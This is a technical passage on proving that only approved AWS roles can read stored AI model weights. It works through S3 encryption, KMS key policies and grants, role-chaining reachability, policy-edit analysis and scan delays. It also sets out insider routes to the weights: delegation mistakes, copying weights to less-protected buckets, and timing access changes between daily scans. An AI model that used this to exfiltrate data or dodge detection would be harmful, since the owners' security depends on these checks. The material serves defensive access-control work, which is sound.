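The bucket "weights" has three readers, and o-lab approved only two of them. The third, Trainer, can read the model only if it can also decrypt the files. To add the key to the proof, o-lab has to find out which key encrypts each file and who may decrypt with it.

### What each encryption option adds

When a KMS key protects a file, KMS also checks that the reader may decrypt with that key, but some encrypted files have no such second check. AWS's *Protecting data with server-side encryption* lists four options for encryption inside S3, which differ in what they add to a proof. The table splits the KMS option in two because either AWS or the customer can manage the key.

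| Option | What a reader needs besides permission on the file | Effect on the list of readers |
|---|---|---|
| Key managed by S3 (the default) | Nothing | None |
| KMS key managed by AWS | Permission to decrypt, under a policy that AWS writes | Keeps out other accounts |
| KMS key managed by the customer | Permission to decrypt, under a policy that the customer writes | Can exclude any role |
| Two layers of encryption, one of them with KMS | Permission to decrypt with the KMS key | Same as for that KMS key |
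| Key supplied by the customer with each request | The key itself | Depends on who has a copy, which policies do not record |

The default encryption protects against someone who steals a disk from a data centre, but it can't keep Trainer out.

A key managed by AWS would keep Trainer out, because AWS does not let other accounts use such a key, but it may do little to restrict roles inside the account. The policy AWS publishes for its managed disk storage key lets every identity in the account use the key through that service. If the managed key for S3 has a similar policy, any role in account 222 with permission on the files could read them. A customer-managed key such as K is better for weights because o-lab can decide which roles in the account may use it.

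Supplying the key with each request is now uncommon. In April 2026, AWS turned this option off by default for new buckets.

Encryption is set per file, so a bucket can hold files encrypted in different ways. If o-lab made K the bucket's default last month, files uploaded earlier would keep their old encryption until somebody copied them again. Trainer could read any file still encrypted with S3-managed keys, and one such file might hold a quarter of the model.

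An upload can also use the wrong KMS key. If a program in account 111 refers to a key by its alias (a short name) when it saves a file to "weights", KMS looks the alias up in account 111. The file could then be encrypted with a key that belongs to the research team. AWS recommends giving the key's full name instead, and a bucket policy can require uploads to use a particular key. Before relying on K, o-lab should check which key encrypts each file in the bucket.

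### Who may use a key

A role's own policy can grant permissions on K only because K's key policy delegates to account 222. According to AWS, nobody has any permission on a KMS key without an explicit allow, not even the key's creator or the account's root user.

For a role in account 222, let I(role) mean that its own policy allows it to decrypt with K. KP(role) and KP(222) mean that K's key policy allows decryption for the role itself and for the account. G(role) means that a grant allows it. If there is no explicit deny and no organisation-level limit, the rule is:

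KeyUser(role) = KP(role) ∨ (I(role) ∧ KP(222)) ∨ G(role)

K's policy names only account 222, which delegates access decisions to that account. Its administrators can therefore let a role use K by editing the role's policy, without changing K's policy.

o-lab could remove this delegation and name Loader and Release in the key policy. The policy would then show every key user, apart from grants, and neither root user would be able to decrypt with K. The risk is that o-lab could lose control of the key. If a key policy gives access to a single user and somebody deletes that user, AWS says the customer has to contact its support staff to regain access. RAND's rule for SL5, which forbids any way to recover a lost key, would accept even a permanent loss.

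A less drastic option is to delegate only some actions, since a key policy statement that names an account delegates only the actions it lists. o-lab could delegate administration of K to account 222 and allow decryption only for Loader and Release by name. The administrators could still change the key policy, as KeyAdmin can now, but editing a role's own policy would no longer be enough to let that role decrypt.

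Grants aside, the rule for a role in another account is the same as for a bucket.

### Grants and conditions

A grant gives access to a key without changing the key's policy. AWS explains that each grant applies to one key and one recipient, which can be an identity in any account or an AWS service. AWS services often create grants to do a task for a user and delete them afterwards. The identities and services that can use a key can therefore change while the policies stay the same.

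On AWS re:Post, AWS's question-and-answer site, users asked why IAM Access Analyzer had reported accounts that were not in their key policy. The reply was that the access came from grants, which AWS's web console did not display at the time. An analyst can get the grants through the KMS API instead.

Grants are easy to translate into logic because each one works like an allow statement with a named recipient, a list of operations and possibly a condition, and can't deny anything. Creating or deleting a grant usually takes effect within seconds but can take several minutes, so a recipient may still be able to decrypt for a short time after somebody deletes the grant.

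Permission to create grants needs as much care as permission to decrypt. Someone who gets it from a policy can let any identity decrypt with the key, even one in another organisation, and even if she isn't allowed to decrypt with it herself. If she gets it from a grant instead, she can pass on only what that grant contains.

Key policies can also have conditions, such as `kms:ViaService`, which limits a key to requests that come through a given AWS service. A statement that required requests to come through S3 would still let Loader download files, because S3 sends the decryption request on Loader's behalf. But Loader could no longer call KMS directly or use K through the disk storage service. That would matter if o-lab also used K for disk snapshots.

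Another condition, `kms:CallerAccount`, is easy to mistake for delegation. AWS combines it with the principal `*` to allow every identity in one account. If K's policy did this for account 222, all four roles there could decrypt with K, even if their own policies didn't allow it. Pipeline and KeyAdmin would become key users but not readers, because neither can get the files.

### The same reader, file and key

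For a principal *p*, a file *f* and a key *k*, a violation of o-lab's claim is:

Get(p, f) ∧ Decrypt(p, k, f) ∧ k = key(f) ∧ p ≠ "222/Loader" ∧ p ≠ "222/Release"

Get is the formula for bucket access, and Decrypt is the formula for key access when S3 makes the request on behalf of *p*. key(f) is the KMS key that encrypts the file. For a file with an S3-managed key, both terms about *k* are not needed, and permission to get the file is enough.

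A simpler method is to list everyone who can get any of the files, list everyone who can use K, and take the names on both lists. This never misses a reader, but it can report people who can't read anything. Suppose a role could get only the files under `weights/logs/` and use K only for files under `weights/models/`. The role would be on both lists, but it couldn't decrypt any of the files it could get.

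The joint formula avoids this mistake because *f* is the same in both parts. KMS can distinguish between files because S3 sends it an encryption context, a label that must be the same for encryption and decryption. The label is normally the file's full name, and a key policy can include a condition on it. Many customers may want to use S3 Bucket Keys, which can cut the cost of KMS requests by up to 99 per cent. With this feature, the label is the bucket's name, so a condition requiring a file name would no longer match. The solver's input must therefore include the setting for each file.

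KMS also blocks one mistake that S3 accepted in o-lab's draft bucket policy. If a customer tries to save a key policy that uses `ForAllValues` with a named part of the encryption context, KMS rejects it with an error that the condition is too permissive.

The key is a weaker barrier against roles that upload weights. AWS requires decrypt permission for multipart uploads, the usual way to send very large files. A program that saves new weights encrypted under K would therefore need to be a key user, and only the bucket's rules would stop it from reading the files it had written. None of o-lab's five roles uploads files, but a real developer would have to include this case.

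### Two readers, and a mistake that adds a third

K has no grants, and its policy delegates only to account 222. The rules give two key users:

| Role | Own policy allows decryption | Key policy delegates to its account | Can decrypt with K | Can get the files | Direct reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader (222) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Release (222) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
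| Pipeline (222) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| KeyAdmin (222) | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Trainer (111) | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

Trainer can get the files, but K's policy does not let its account decrypt them. The violation formula has no solution and the direct readers are exactly the approved set, so o-lab's claim is true.

A small change could make it false. Suppose the research team builds a program called Evaluator, which runs under its own role in account 111 and needs K for some test data. An engineer uses the AWS console to add account 111 to K's key users. The console then adds a statement to K's policy that lets account 111 encrypt and decrypt with K.

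Trainer's own policy has allowed it to decrypt with any key all along, so the new statement is all it needs. The solver would now return a counterexample:

- **Principal:** the role Trainer in account 111
- **File:** `weights/part-1`
- **Key:** K

A reviewer could easily approve the change because it does not mention Trainer or the bucket. The engineer should have named Evaluator's role instead of the whole account.

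o-lab can guard against such mistakes with a deny statement in K's policy that blocks decryption by everyone except Loader and Release. AWS says that a deny in a key policy overrides grants as well as allow statements. With `StringNotEquals` as the operator, the statement would also block requests that carry no role name. The proof would then be very short, since no change to a role's policy and no grant could add a reader. It would last until someone edited the deny statement.

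### The gap in IAM Access Analyzer

AWS customers can't get the list of key users directly from IAM Access Analyzer. AWS's global guide in April 2026 and its guide for the China regions in May both listed KMS keys among the resources for external findings but not among those for internal findings. In July, AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer filter keys* still said that internal analysers support fewer resource types, but it didn't name the missing ones. AWS may have added KMS keys to internal findings since then.

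The gap hides the mistake with Evaluator. The engineer's change to K's policy lets Trainer read the model, but if o-lab analyses the whole organisation, no finding changes. The internal findings for the bucket list Loader, Release and Trainer both before and after the change, and the external analyser reports nothing about K because account 111 is inside the organisation.

A narrower zone of trust would reveal it. With account 222 as the zone, the external analyser would report that account 111 can use K. o-lab can even establish its claim this way, by combining two results for account 222 under the actual policies:

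1. The external analyser has no finding for K, so no user or role outside account 222 can decrypt with it.
2. The internal analyser's findings for the bucket are Loader and Release, so no other user or role in account 222 can get the files.

Every direct reader must be in account 222 and able to get the files, which leaves only Loader and Release. The exceptions, which o-lab already knows about, are the root users and AWS's own services. A grant to a service would have to come from the list of grants.

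The shortcut works because everyone in account 222 who can get the files is approved. If a backup role there could get the files but not decrypt them, the internal analyser would report the role, and the external finding on K would not help to rule it out. o-lab would then have to give a solver K's policy and grants, any organisation-level policies and the role's own policy. It would need to do this only for roles that can already get the files, usually far fewer than all the roles in the organisation.

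If o-lab replaced the delegation to account 222 with statements for Loader and Release alone, the external analyser could no longer read K's policy and would report an Access Denied error for K. AWS's remedy is to add a statement letting the analyser's role read the key's description and policy and list its grants. These permissions do not include decryption, so the analyser would not become a reader. Customers can also create rules that archive findings with errors. Such a rule would be dangerous here, because the list of active findings would look the same whether the analyser had cleared K or failed to read its policy.

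### Keys for attested code

The approved set lists roles, but any program that obtains Loader's credentials can act as Loader. A key policy can also require evidence, called attestation, about the program that will receive the decrypted key.

AWS's version uses Nitro Enclaves, isolated virtual machines that nobody can log in to. When an enclave starts, the platform computes a measurement of its software image, a long number that in practice changes if anyone alters the image. The enclave then requests decryption as follows:

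1. The platform signs a document that contains the measurement and a public key from the enclave.
2. The enclave sends this document to KMS with the encrypted data key.
3. KMS checks the signature and compares the measurement with the value in the key policy.
4. If they match, KMS encrypts the data key with the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave can open it.

Adding this condition to K would break ordinary downloads, because S3 sends the decryption request for K and has no attestation document from an enclave. o-lab would instead have to encrypt the weights before uploading them, using a data key protected by a separate KMS key, E. Anyone who downloaded a file from the bucket would get only encrypted data, and the enclave would call KMS to decrypt the data key.

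The policy can check the measurement with the condition key `kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384`. Let *image* be its value in a request and *h* the measurement of the approved image. The solver looks for a permitted decryption that does not meet the condition:

DecryptE ∧ ¬(imageExists ∧ image = h)

If the query has no solution, KMS will release data keys protected by E only to an enclave with the approved image. The query would catch a second allow statement that lacks the condition, or an operator ending in `IfExists`, which would let through requests without attestation.

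A grant can't require a measurement, because its conditions can refer only to the encryption context or to the AWS resource that a request serves. A condition in an allow statement wouldn't restrict the grant either, so o-lab should put the requirement in a deny statement that blocks decryption when the measurement is missing or different from *h*.

Policy analysis cannot show that the approved program keeps the weights inside the enclave. The measurement identifies an image but does not describe what it does. A debugging function in the image could send the weights to another server even though every decryption meets the condition. To rule this out, o-lab would have to review the program's code and then confirm that building that code produces an image with the measurement *h*.

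## Finding identities that can gain access by indirect steps

o-lab has proved that only Loader and Release can read the weights, but the proof describes permissions at one moment. A principal can later act under another identity, or somebody can change the rules. Pipeline can't read the files, yet it can become Loader, which can. o-lab therefore needs a second claim: no unapproved principal can reach the weights through any series of requests that the policies permit.

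### Changing identity or changing the rules

The simplest indirect step is to take on another role. AWS treats this as an ordinary request with the role as its resource, so a solver can analyse it in the same way as a download. An identity can also chain these steps. *Compositional reasoning techniques for role reachability analyses in identity systems*, an Amazon patent by Cook, Gacek and colleagues (2022), describes a user who takes on role B and then, working as B, takes on role C in another account, even though the user's own policy doesn't mention C.

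A person can also gain access by controlling a machine or job that runs under a role. If she can start a job under Loader, or replace the program on a server that uses Loader, the job or program can read the files for her, so she doesn't need to ask AWS for Loader's credentials. *SkyEye* (2025), a paper on AWS permissions, gives an example in which code on Lambda, a service that runs programs on demand, calls other services that take on further roles. It warns that static policy analysis tools often miss such chains.

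Some of these steps depend on systems that the cloud's policies don't cover. An engineer who can merge changes to the loading program in o-lab's code repository has a route to the weights that no AWS policy records. The analyst has to add such routes by hand, using the access lists of the repository and the job scheduler.

The remaining way to gain access indirectly is to change a rule, such as a role's policy, a key policy, a grant or a trust policy. Either adding a rule that allows access or deleting one that denies it can let a new identity read the weights. On Google Cloud, moving a resource can also have this effect. *Model Checking Access Control Policies* (Gouglidis, Kagia and Hu, 2023) explains that a project inherits the policies of the folder above it, so a project that is moved loses the permissions inherited from its old folder and gains those of the new one.

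### Searching backwards from the readers

To find everyone who can become a reader by taking on roles, the analyst starts with the direct readers and works backwards. She adds every principal that can take on a member of the set, then every principal that can take on one of the new members, and so on. If R₀ is the set of direct readers, each round produces a new set:

Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {p : p has a permitted step to some q in Rₙ}

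The search stops when a round adds no new principals, which must happen eventually because their number is fixed and every earlier round adds at least one. The result is a graph with an arrow from *p* to *q* wherever *p* can assume *q*'s identity. Jobs and machines add arrows in the same way.

The final set contains every principal that can reach the weights, as long as no arrows are missing and the policies stay the same. Any chain of steps from a principal outside the set to the weights would have to pass through a direct reader, which is in the set, so one of its steps would lead from a non-member to a member. The last round found no such step.

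The solver decides whether each arrow exists. For a role *q* in account 222, let T(p) and T(222) mean that its trust policy allows the principal *p* itself or the account, and let I(p) mean that *p*'s own policy allows it to take on *q*. Without any denies or limits, the rule for a principal in the same account is:

TakesOn(p, q) = T(p) ∨ (I(p) ∧ T(222))

A principal from another account always needs an allow in its own policy. For steps within one account, Cook and colleagues give a simpler rule that requires only that the trust policy trusts the principal and that the principal's own policy contains no deny. This works if the trust policy names the principal. A tool that applied the rule to Loader, whose trust policy names all of account 222, would wrongly report that Release and KeyAdmin can become Loader. The patent uses a rough over-approximation within accounts to gain speed.

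Each step needs its own variables for details such as the network address. In the patent's example, the trust policies accept requests only from certain address ranges, and the user can move to a different machine between steps. A formula with one address for the whole chain could miss this route. The proof about the file and the key had to share variables instead, because a single download involves only one file.

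Some arrows also depend on which steps a principal took earlier. AWS lets a session carry labels called tags, and some tags pass to the next session when the principal takes on another role. A trust policy can require a tag that a principal gets only by following certain chains. Cook and colleagues include these tags in their model. A simpler analysis could let each tag have any value, which might produce false alarms but would not miss a chain.

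Searching backwards from the weights takes much less computing than checking every pair of roles. Cook and colleagues wrote that large organisations typically have tens of thousands of roles. With 10,000 roles there are about 100 million ordered pairs, and checking them all at IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer's median speed would take about 210 days of computing. If the backward search found 20 identities that could gain access to the weights, it would need only 200,000 checks, or about ten hours. The patent instead maps every route between roles, and makes this manageable by splitting the work by account and running the parts on many machines.

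### Pipeline becomes the third reader

For o-lab, the search starts with Loader and Release. Loader's trust policy delegates to account 222, and Pipeline is the only role there whose own policy allows it to take on Loader, so the first round adds Pipeline. In the second round, the solver finds no identity that can take on Pipeline, so the search stops with three readers.

The claim about direct readers is still true, but the claim about indirect access is false. o-lab can approve Pipeline or remove its permission to become Loader. It could also rewrite Loader's trust policy to name only the identity that the loading servers need, instead of the whole account. As with K's key policy, editing another role's own policy would then not be enough to let that role become Loader.

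Assuming a role does not add its permissions to those the principal already has. If a principal has permission to fetch the files under one identity but can decrypt them only under another, S3 will refuse the download, because KMS checks the identity that requested the file.

### Why policy edits are harder to analyse

Role-taking is easy to search because it leaves every policy unchanged and a principal that takes on a role can return to its old identity, so no step rules out a later one. Policy edits are harder to search because each can produce any of countless new policies. Someone with the right permissions can also create roles that did not exist when the analysis began.

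Policy changes can remove permissions as well as add them. Shevrin and Margalit (2023), in *Detecting Multi-Step IAM Attacks in AWS Environments via Model Checking*, point out that one new policy can contain both an allow and a deny. So an attacker might have to give up one permission to gain a more useful one. An analysis that only added permissions would not represent this trade-off exactly.

In one example, an administrator role manages one department's roles but is not allowed to change itself. Only another department's roles can access a particular bucket. The administrator can create a new role, give it control over bucket policies, and use that role to remove the bucket's restriction. Neither original policy looks especially dangerous or gives the administrator access to the bucket.

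In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied this problem in a general form. They represented permissions as a matrix, with a row for each subject, such as a user or a program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Subjects are also objects, so one subject can have rights over another.

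A system also has a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, performs one or more basic operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or an object. The safety problem is to determine, for a given starting matrix and right, whether any sequence of commands could put that right into a cell that did not already contain it.

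Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no program can solve the safety problem for every system. They showed that the matrix can simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the square becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Commands carry out the machine's moves and create a new subject whenever it needs more tape. One right appears only if the machine halts. A program that always solved the safety problem could therefore determine whether any Turing machine halts, which is impossible.

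The problem is decidable, meaning a program can always find the answer, if every command performs only one basic operation. It is also decidable if no command can create a subject or object, although it is then PSPACE-complete, like the analysis of wildcard patterns. Harrison and Ruzzo showed in 1978 that banning deletion alone does not make the problem decidable.

This result rules out any single method that correctly analyses every system fitting the general model. It does not rule out analysing o-lab, and many individual systems are easy to analyse. A cloud that caps the number of accounts, roles and policies, and the length of each policy, has finitely many possible configurations. An exhaustive search would therefore end in principle, but there could be far too many configurations to search in practice.

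### Assuming the worst about editors

The simplest practical approach is to add everyone who can edit a relevant policy to the set of readers, without predicting exactly what they would write. For o-lab, the relevant policies include the bucket policy, K's key policy, and the trust policies and permissions of every role already in the set. In a company with deny rules or organisation-level limits, the set should also include anyone who can remove them.

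This adds KeyAdmin, so four of the five roles are now in the set. Including KeyAdmin is too pessimistic. It can give itself permission to decrypt with K, but no key policy can give it permission to get objects from the bucket, so it can never read the files alone.

A more precise test is to replace each policy that an unapproved principal can edit with the most permissive one possible, then run the solver again. Shevrin and Margalit also assume that attackers make the most permissive edit, so they don't have to model the text of every possible edit. If the new permissions let somebody edit another policy, the analyst replaces that one too and repeats the test. The analyst should also treat anyone who can create roles and set their permissions as already having the most powerful role they could create.

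In o-lab's case, KeyAdmin can rewrite K's policy, so the test assumes that K's policy lets everyone decrypt. The solver now returns Trainer, as it would after the engineer's mistake with Evaluator, so one edit by KeyAdmin would be enough to give Trainer access. A role in account 999 would still have no access because the bucket policy does not allow that account.

| Role | Can read the weights now | Can become a reader by taking on a role | Can edit a policy that guards the weights | Could read after one edit by KeyAdmin |
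|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loader | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes |
| Release | Yes | Not needed | No | Yes |
| Pipeline | No | Yes, as Loader | No | Yes, as Loader |
| KeyAdmin | No | No | Yes, K's key policy | No |
| Trainer | No | No | No | Yes |

Keeping KeyAdmin on a watch list is sensible even though it can't read the files itself. An engineer who can sign in as both KeyAdmin and Trainer could read the weights alone, and two colleagues who hold one role each could do it together. If o-lab removes the bucket policy's grant to account 111, no key policy, however permissive, will create a new direct reader.

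A real company's list of editors may be much longer than its list of direct readers. The editors could include account administrators, the owners of automated deployment systems and anyone who can change the organisation's policies. If the list of editors is too long to defend, the company needs to limit who can edit which policies.

### What researchers have measured

*CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) represents permissions as short records. In o-lab's terms, one record would be "Pipeline can take on Loader". Longer records cover edits, such as "KeyAdmin can add the record 'Trainer can decrypt with K'". The paper's tool, CloudExploit, passes these records to a planner, a program that searches for the shortest sequence of actions leading to a goal. The paper proves that finding an attack path in its model is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

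The researchers ran CloudExploit on the cloud configurations of 14 commercial organisations, with hundreds to thousands of identities and data stores. It found 507 non-administrator users whose accounts would let an attacker who took them over carry out at least one of six kinds of attack. Most attacks needed only two or three actions, which indicates that the users often already had the dangerous permissions. Longer attacks typically involved taking on roles or inheriting permissions from groups.

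These results are good evidence that dangerous permissions are common, but 507 is not the number of people who could read secret data, because the six kinds of attack include deleting resources and encrypting data for ransom. Kazdagli and colleagues also compared CloudExploit with PMapper, a public tool for finding indirect routes, which flagged far fewer users. The comparison favours CloudExploit because PMapper looks only for ways to gain higher privileges.

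CloudExploit also detected 19 of the 31 attacks in a benchmark by Bishop Fox, a security testing company. The other 12 involved services that the researchers had left out of their model to keep it small. The omitted services included SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning service, which a developer might well use to run jobs that load weights.

The planner sometimes ran out of memory, so the researchers split the data by account and, when needed, into groups of users. Splitting it could hide routes that cross accounts, such as Trainer's, so a run that finds no attack is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists.

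Shevrin and Margalit's method can prove that no sequence of the steps it models lets an identity gain access. It uses a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach, to look for an attack with one step, then two, and so on. The model checker can also try to prove that if the last several steps were safe, the next one must be safe, which would rule out attacks of any length. To speed up the search, Shevrin and Margalit first replace text comparisons with true-or-false variables.

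In Shevrin and Margalit's tests on accounts with hundreds of resources, the model checker found attacks of up to five steps in under a minute. This is encouraging for o-lab, because the accounts that hold weights could be about that size. The method also found existing mistakes in real AWS environments. However, a finite model can contain only a fixed number of roles, and Shevrin and Margalit acknowledge that it cannot find routes that depend on exploits nobody has added to it. They also leave out network barriers such as firewalls, so some of the attacks might fail in practice.

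Gouglidis and colleagues apply model checking to Google Cloud. Their three worked examples come from Google's documentation and have fixed policies. The examples show how to express inherited permissions in logic, but they don't test indirect access or performance at a large company.

### Whether AWS's findings follow role-taking

AWS does not state that the internal findings of IAM Access Analyzer follow role-taking. Its description of the findings mentions "complex access paths", but explains them as access through a combination of identity and resource policies. That explanation covers Trainer's access to the bucket but not Pipeline's ability to become Loader.

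Elsewhere, AWS describes a finding as a "possible access path" between a user or role and a resource, which could include a chain of roles. But AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer error findings* refers to failed analyses of a specific pair of a principal and a resource. The most natural reading is that the analyser checks only what each principal can do with its own permissions. If so, o-lab should expect findings for Loader and Release but not for Pipeline, which it can test by looking for Pipeline in the findings for its bucket.

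The model by Barnett and colleagues can check each step in a series of requests where one role assumes another, but it does not search through the series. Its delegation chains do not provide this search, because each chain belongs to a single request.

O-lab also cannot use internal findings to list the insiders who can assume the Loader role, because those findings do not cover access to roles. With account 222 as the zone of trust, the external analyser would report any outside account that could assume Loader. To find steps within account 222, o-lab has to run the backward search itself or use another tool.

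### Copies need their own proofs

A job that can read the weights may also be able to copy them somewhere else. Suppose o-lab lets Release write to a bucket called "scratch" in account 111. Release reads a file from "weights", S3 decrypts it, and Release saves the contents in "scratch". By default, S3 encrypts the new copy with a key that S3 manages, so K doesn't protect the copy.

Trainer's own policy lets it get any object, and it is in the same account as "scratch", so it can read the copy. Nobody has changed a policy or taken on another role, and every proof about the bucket "weights" is still correct. One of the organisations in Kazdagli and colleagues' study had a similar problem. A user there could read a store marked as sensitive and also had access to a public one, so an attacker with that user's account could have moved the data out. But the organisation had a store of synthetic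 sensitive data that almost all users could read for software development, so some of the alarms there may have been harmless.

*Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) presents a method for tracing data in this way between connected devices. It analyses the policies that control which devices can exchange messages through AWS. A solver determines whether one device can send a message that another can receive. If so, the tool connects them in a graph, and an ordinary graph search finds every device that the information could eventually reach.

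In their smart building example, information from a first-floor door lock should stay within that floor's access system. But the lock can send messages to a presence sensor, and a second-floor light bulb can receive the sensor's messages because the light bulbs' policy is too broad. Checking only the lock's permissions would not reveal this route.

Ceragioli and colleagues also tested the tool on 258 real policies assigned to simulated devices. It built the graph in under 64 seconds and answered 1,000 questions about possible routes in less than a tenth of a second on average. The devices' connections were random, and messaging policies differ from storage policies, so these times are only a rough guide for model weights, but the method itself applies well. Ceragioli and colleagues assume that a compromised device will do anything its policies permit, and o-lab should assume the same of any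 job that can read the weights.

For storage, the analyst starts with the bucket "weights" and adds every place where one of its readers can write. She then finds the readers of those places, including indirect readers, and repeats both steps until she finds no new places or readers. If Loader may write to any bucket in the organisation, the list will include every bucket and be almost useless. o-lab should therefore limit where Loader and Release can write before running this search. Keeping only a small number of central copies, as RAND wants at SL3, would also keep the search short.

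Each place on the list needs its own proof, and the proof depends on the type of storage:

| Copy | What the proof must cover |
|---|---|
| Another bucket | The bucket's own policy, its readers and the key for each file |
| A disk snapshot | Everyone who can share the snapshot or create a disk from it, and the key that encrypts it |
| A shared file system | Everyone who can connect to it, and the file permissions on the machines that do |

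On a shared file system, cloud policies may control which machines can connect, while the operating system controls which users of those machines can open a file. A proof based on cloud policies alone would then have to count everyone with an account on a connected machine as a possible reader.

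## Keeping the result valid as permissions change

o-lab's proofs hold for the policies that the solver received. If someone edits K's policy an hour later, the claim may become false, and the old proof does not cover the new policy. A new role, a new grant or a file uploaded under a different key can have the same effect. Some changes are safe without a new proof. An edit that only deletes allow statements or adds denies can't create a direct reader.

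o-lab can keep its result valid in two ways. It can scan its live policies repeatedly and react when a new reader appears, or it can test each proposed change and refuse the bad ones.

### How long a new reader can go unnoticed

IAM Access Analyzer takes longer to notice some changes than others. The delays below come from AWS's documentation. The last column, calculated from those delays, gives the slowest connection that could copy a 2-terabyte model within each delay.

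| Change at o-lab | Analyser that reports it | Delay | Speed needed to copy 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| K's policy or the bucket policy admits account 999 | External | Up to 30 minutes | 8.9 gigabits per second |
| Someone turns off Block Public Access for the account, which exposes a public bucket policy | External | Up to 6 hours | 740 megabits per second |
| Someone removes an RCP that kept outsiders away from the bucket | External | Up to 24 hours | 185 megabits per second |
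| KeyAdmin's own policy gains permission to get the weight files | Internal | Until the next daily scan | 185 megabits per second |

A single cloud server can reach 10 gigabits per second, at which speed 2 terabytes take about 27 minutes to copy. A thief could therefore finish before even the fastest of these scans. If a compressed copy a tenth of the size were good enough, as RAND advises developers to assume, copying it would take less than three minutes.

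The delay is longest for the organisation-level limits, although they protect the most. AWS says that changing an RCP does not trigger a new scan of the bucket, so the analyser detects the effect only at its next periodic scan.

A finding also has to lead to action. AWS customers can automatically send new findings to the responsible team through EventBridge, AWS's event-routing service. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) lists some of AWS's ready-made repair scripts, including one that detaches a policy from every user, group and role, and another that restores a bucket's public-access block. These scripts shorten the response, but they can't start until the scan has found the problem.

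An insider could also open access just after a daily scan and close it before the next one. The analyser examines policies, not access logs of actual downloads, so it might miss this. Scanning is still worthwhile because many mistakes go unexploited for weeks, and it can catch changes that bypassed every earlier check.

### Checking a change before it takes effect

The engineer's edit for Evaluator, which added account 111 to K's key users, is a good test for the second approach. K's old policy delegates every action on K to account 222. With *p* for the principal and *a* for the action, the two versions are:

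- Old = p = "222"
- New = p = "222" ∨ (p = "111" ∧ (a = "kms:Encrypt" ∨ a = "kms:Decrypt"))

AWS's *Validate policies with IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes three checks that a customer can run on a policy before deploying it. One looks for access that the old version did not allow, one for actions that the customer has forbidden, and one for public access. For this edit, they amount to the following queries:

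| Check | Query | Solution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `CheckNoNewAccess` | New ∧ ¬Old | Account 111 decrypts with K | Fail |
| `CheckAccessNotGranted`, with decryption forbidden | New ∧ a = "kms:Decrypt" | Account 111 or 222 decrypts with K | Fail |
| `CheckNoPublicAccess` | New ∧ p ≠ "222" ∧ p ≠ "111" | None | Pass |

The public-access check accepts KMS keys as well as buckets, but it is too weak here. If "public" means the same as in Block Public Access, which is the assumption behind the third query, a policy that named a stranger's account would pass. The check for forbidden actions is too strict, because K exists so that somebody can decrypt with it and even the old policy would have failed. o-lab could submit only the added statement to this check, or use it on the policies of roles that should never decrypt anything.

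The first check, which applies the less-or-equally-permissive test, correctly stops the edit. But it would also stop the better edit, which names Evaluator's role instead of the whole account, because that is new access too. o-lab could instead compare the new policy with a boundary policy, which AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* calls a reference policy. For K, it could be:

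Reference = ¬(a = "kms:Decrypt" ∧ p ≠ "222" ∧ p ≠ "111/Evaluator")

The query New ∧ ¬Reference still finds account 111, while the edit that names Evaluator passes.

Even this doesn't establish o-lab's claim. The bucket policy admits account 111, so Evaluator would become a reader if its own policy let it get the weight files, and none of the three checks takes that policy into account. To find out, o-lab has to repeat its violation query with the proposed key policy in place of the old one:

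Get(p, f) ∧ DecryptNew(p, K, f) ∧ p ≠ "222/Loader" ∧ p ≠ "222/Release"

For the engineer's edit, the solver returns Trainer. For the narrower edit, it finds a solution only if Evaluator can get the files.

Comparing two versions of one policy can also miss a deleted deny. Suppose account 222 had a role called Backup whose own policy let it get any object, and the bucket policy contained a deny for Backup. Deleting the deny would let Backup get the weight files. But the bucket policy never allowed Backup's requests, so under Zelkova's formula it allows the same requests before and after the deletion, and the comparison finds nothing new. The full query would find Backup once it could also decrypt the files.

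Companies can run these checks automatically. In AWS's demonstration, a developer proposes a policy change in a code repository, two checks run, and the results appear as a comment on the proposal. The test change would have let a server pass a sensitive role to another service and delete database tables, and it failed both checks. Passing a role matters for o-lab because it is one way to start a job under Loader. In the intended routine, policies that meet the company's standards go on to deployment and developers revise the rest (AWS, 2024).

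The routine prevents bad changes only if nobody can bypass it. In AWS's web console, the check for new access is optional, so KeyAdmin could skip it. o-lab would have to let only the deployment system's role edit K's policy. Anyone who controls that system or can loosen the checks would then have an indirect route to the weights, as KeyAdmin does now. AWS's demonstration keeps the reference policy and the list of forbidden actions in a bucket, which would also need protection.

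### Denials above the account

An organisation-level denial can make most of these checks unnecessary for direct readers. Suppose o-lab adopts the RCP on account 222 that reserves the objects in "weights" for Loader and Release. Every permitted request must then also satisfy:

Limit = ¬(a = "s3:GetObject" ∧ "weights/" is a prefix of r ∧ p ≠ "222/Loader" ∧ p ≠ "222/Release")

A violation of o-lab's claim would be a request by some other principal to get one of these objects, and any such request makes Limit false. This contradiction does not depend on the bucket policy, K's policy or any role's own policy, so administrators of accounts 111 and 222 can rewrite all of these policies without adding a direct reader. Service-linked roles are an exception, because RCPs do not restrict them.

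The denial fixes which roles can read the weights, but not who can use those roles. An administrator in account 222 could still edit Loader's trust policy to let another identity use that role. o-lab could block such edits with an SCP.

The organisation's management account controls SCPs and RCPs, so its administrators can still widen the approved set. It can also delegate this control to another account. The limits don't apply inside the management account, so o-lab should not keep weights there. They would also stop applying to account 222 if it left the organisation.

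Removing the RCP creates a new reader only if another policy allows the access. If o-lab also keeps its bucket and key policies tight, an attacker needs one edit at organisation level and another inside an account. Giving different people the power to make each edit would make it hard for one insider to make both. But if the bucket policy still admits account 111 and K's policy has been loosened, removing the RCP would be enough to let Trainer in.

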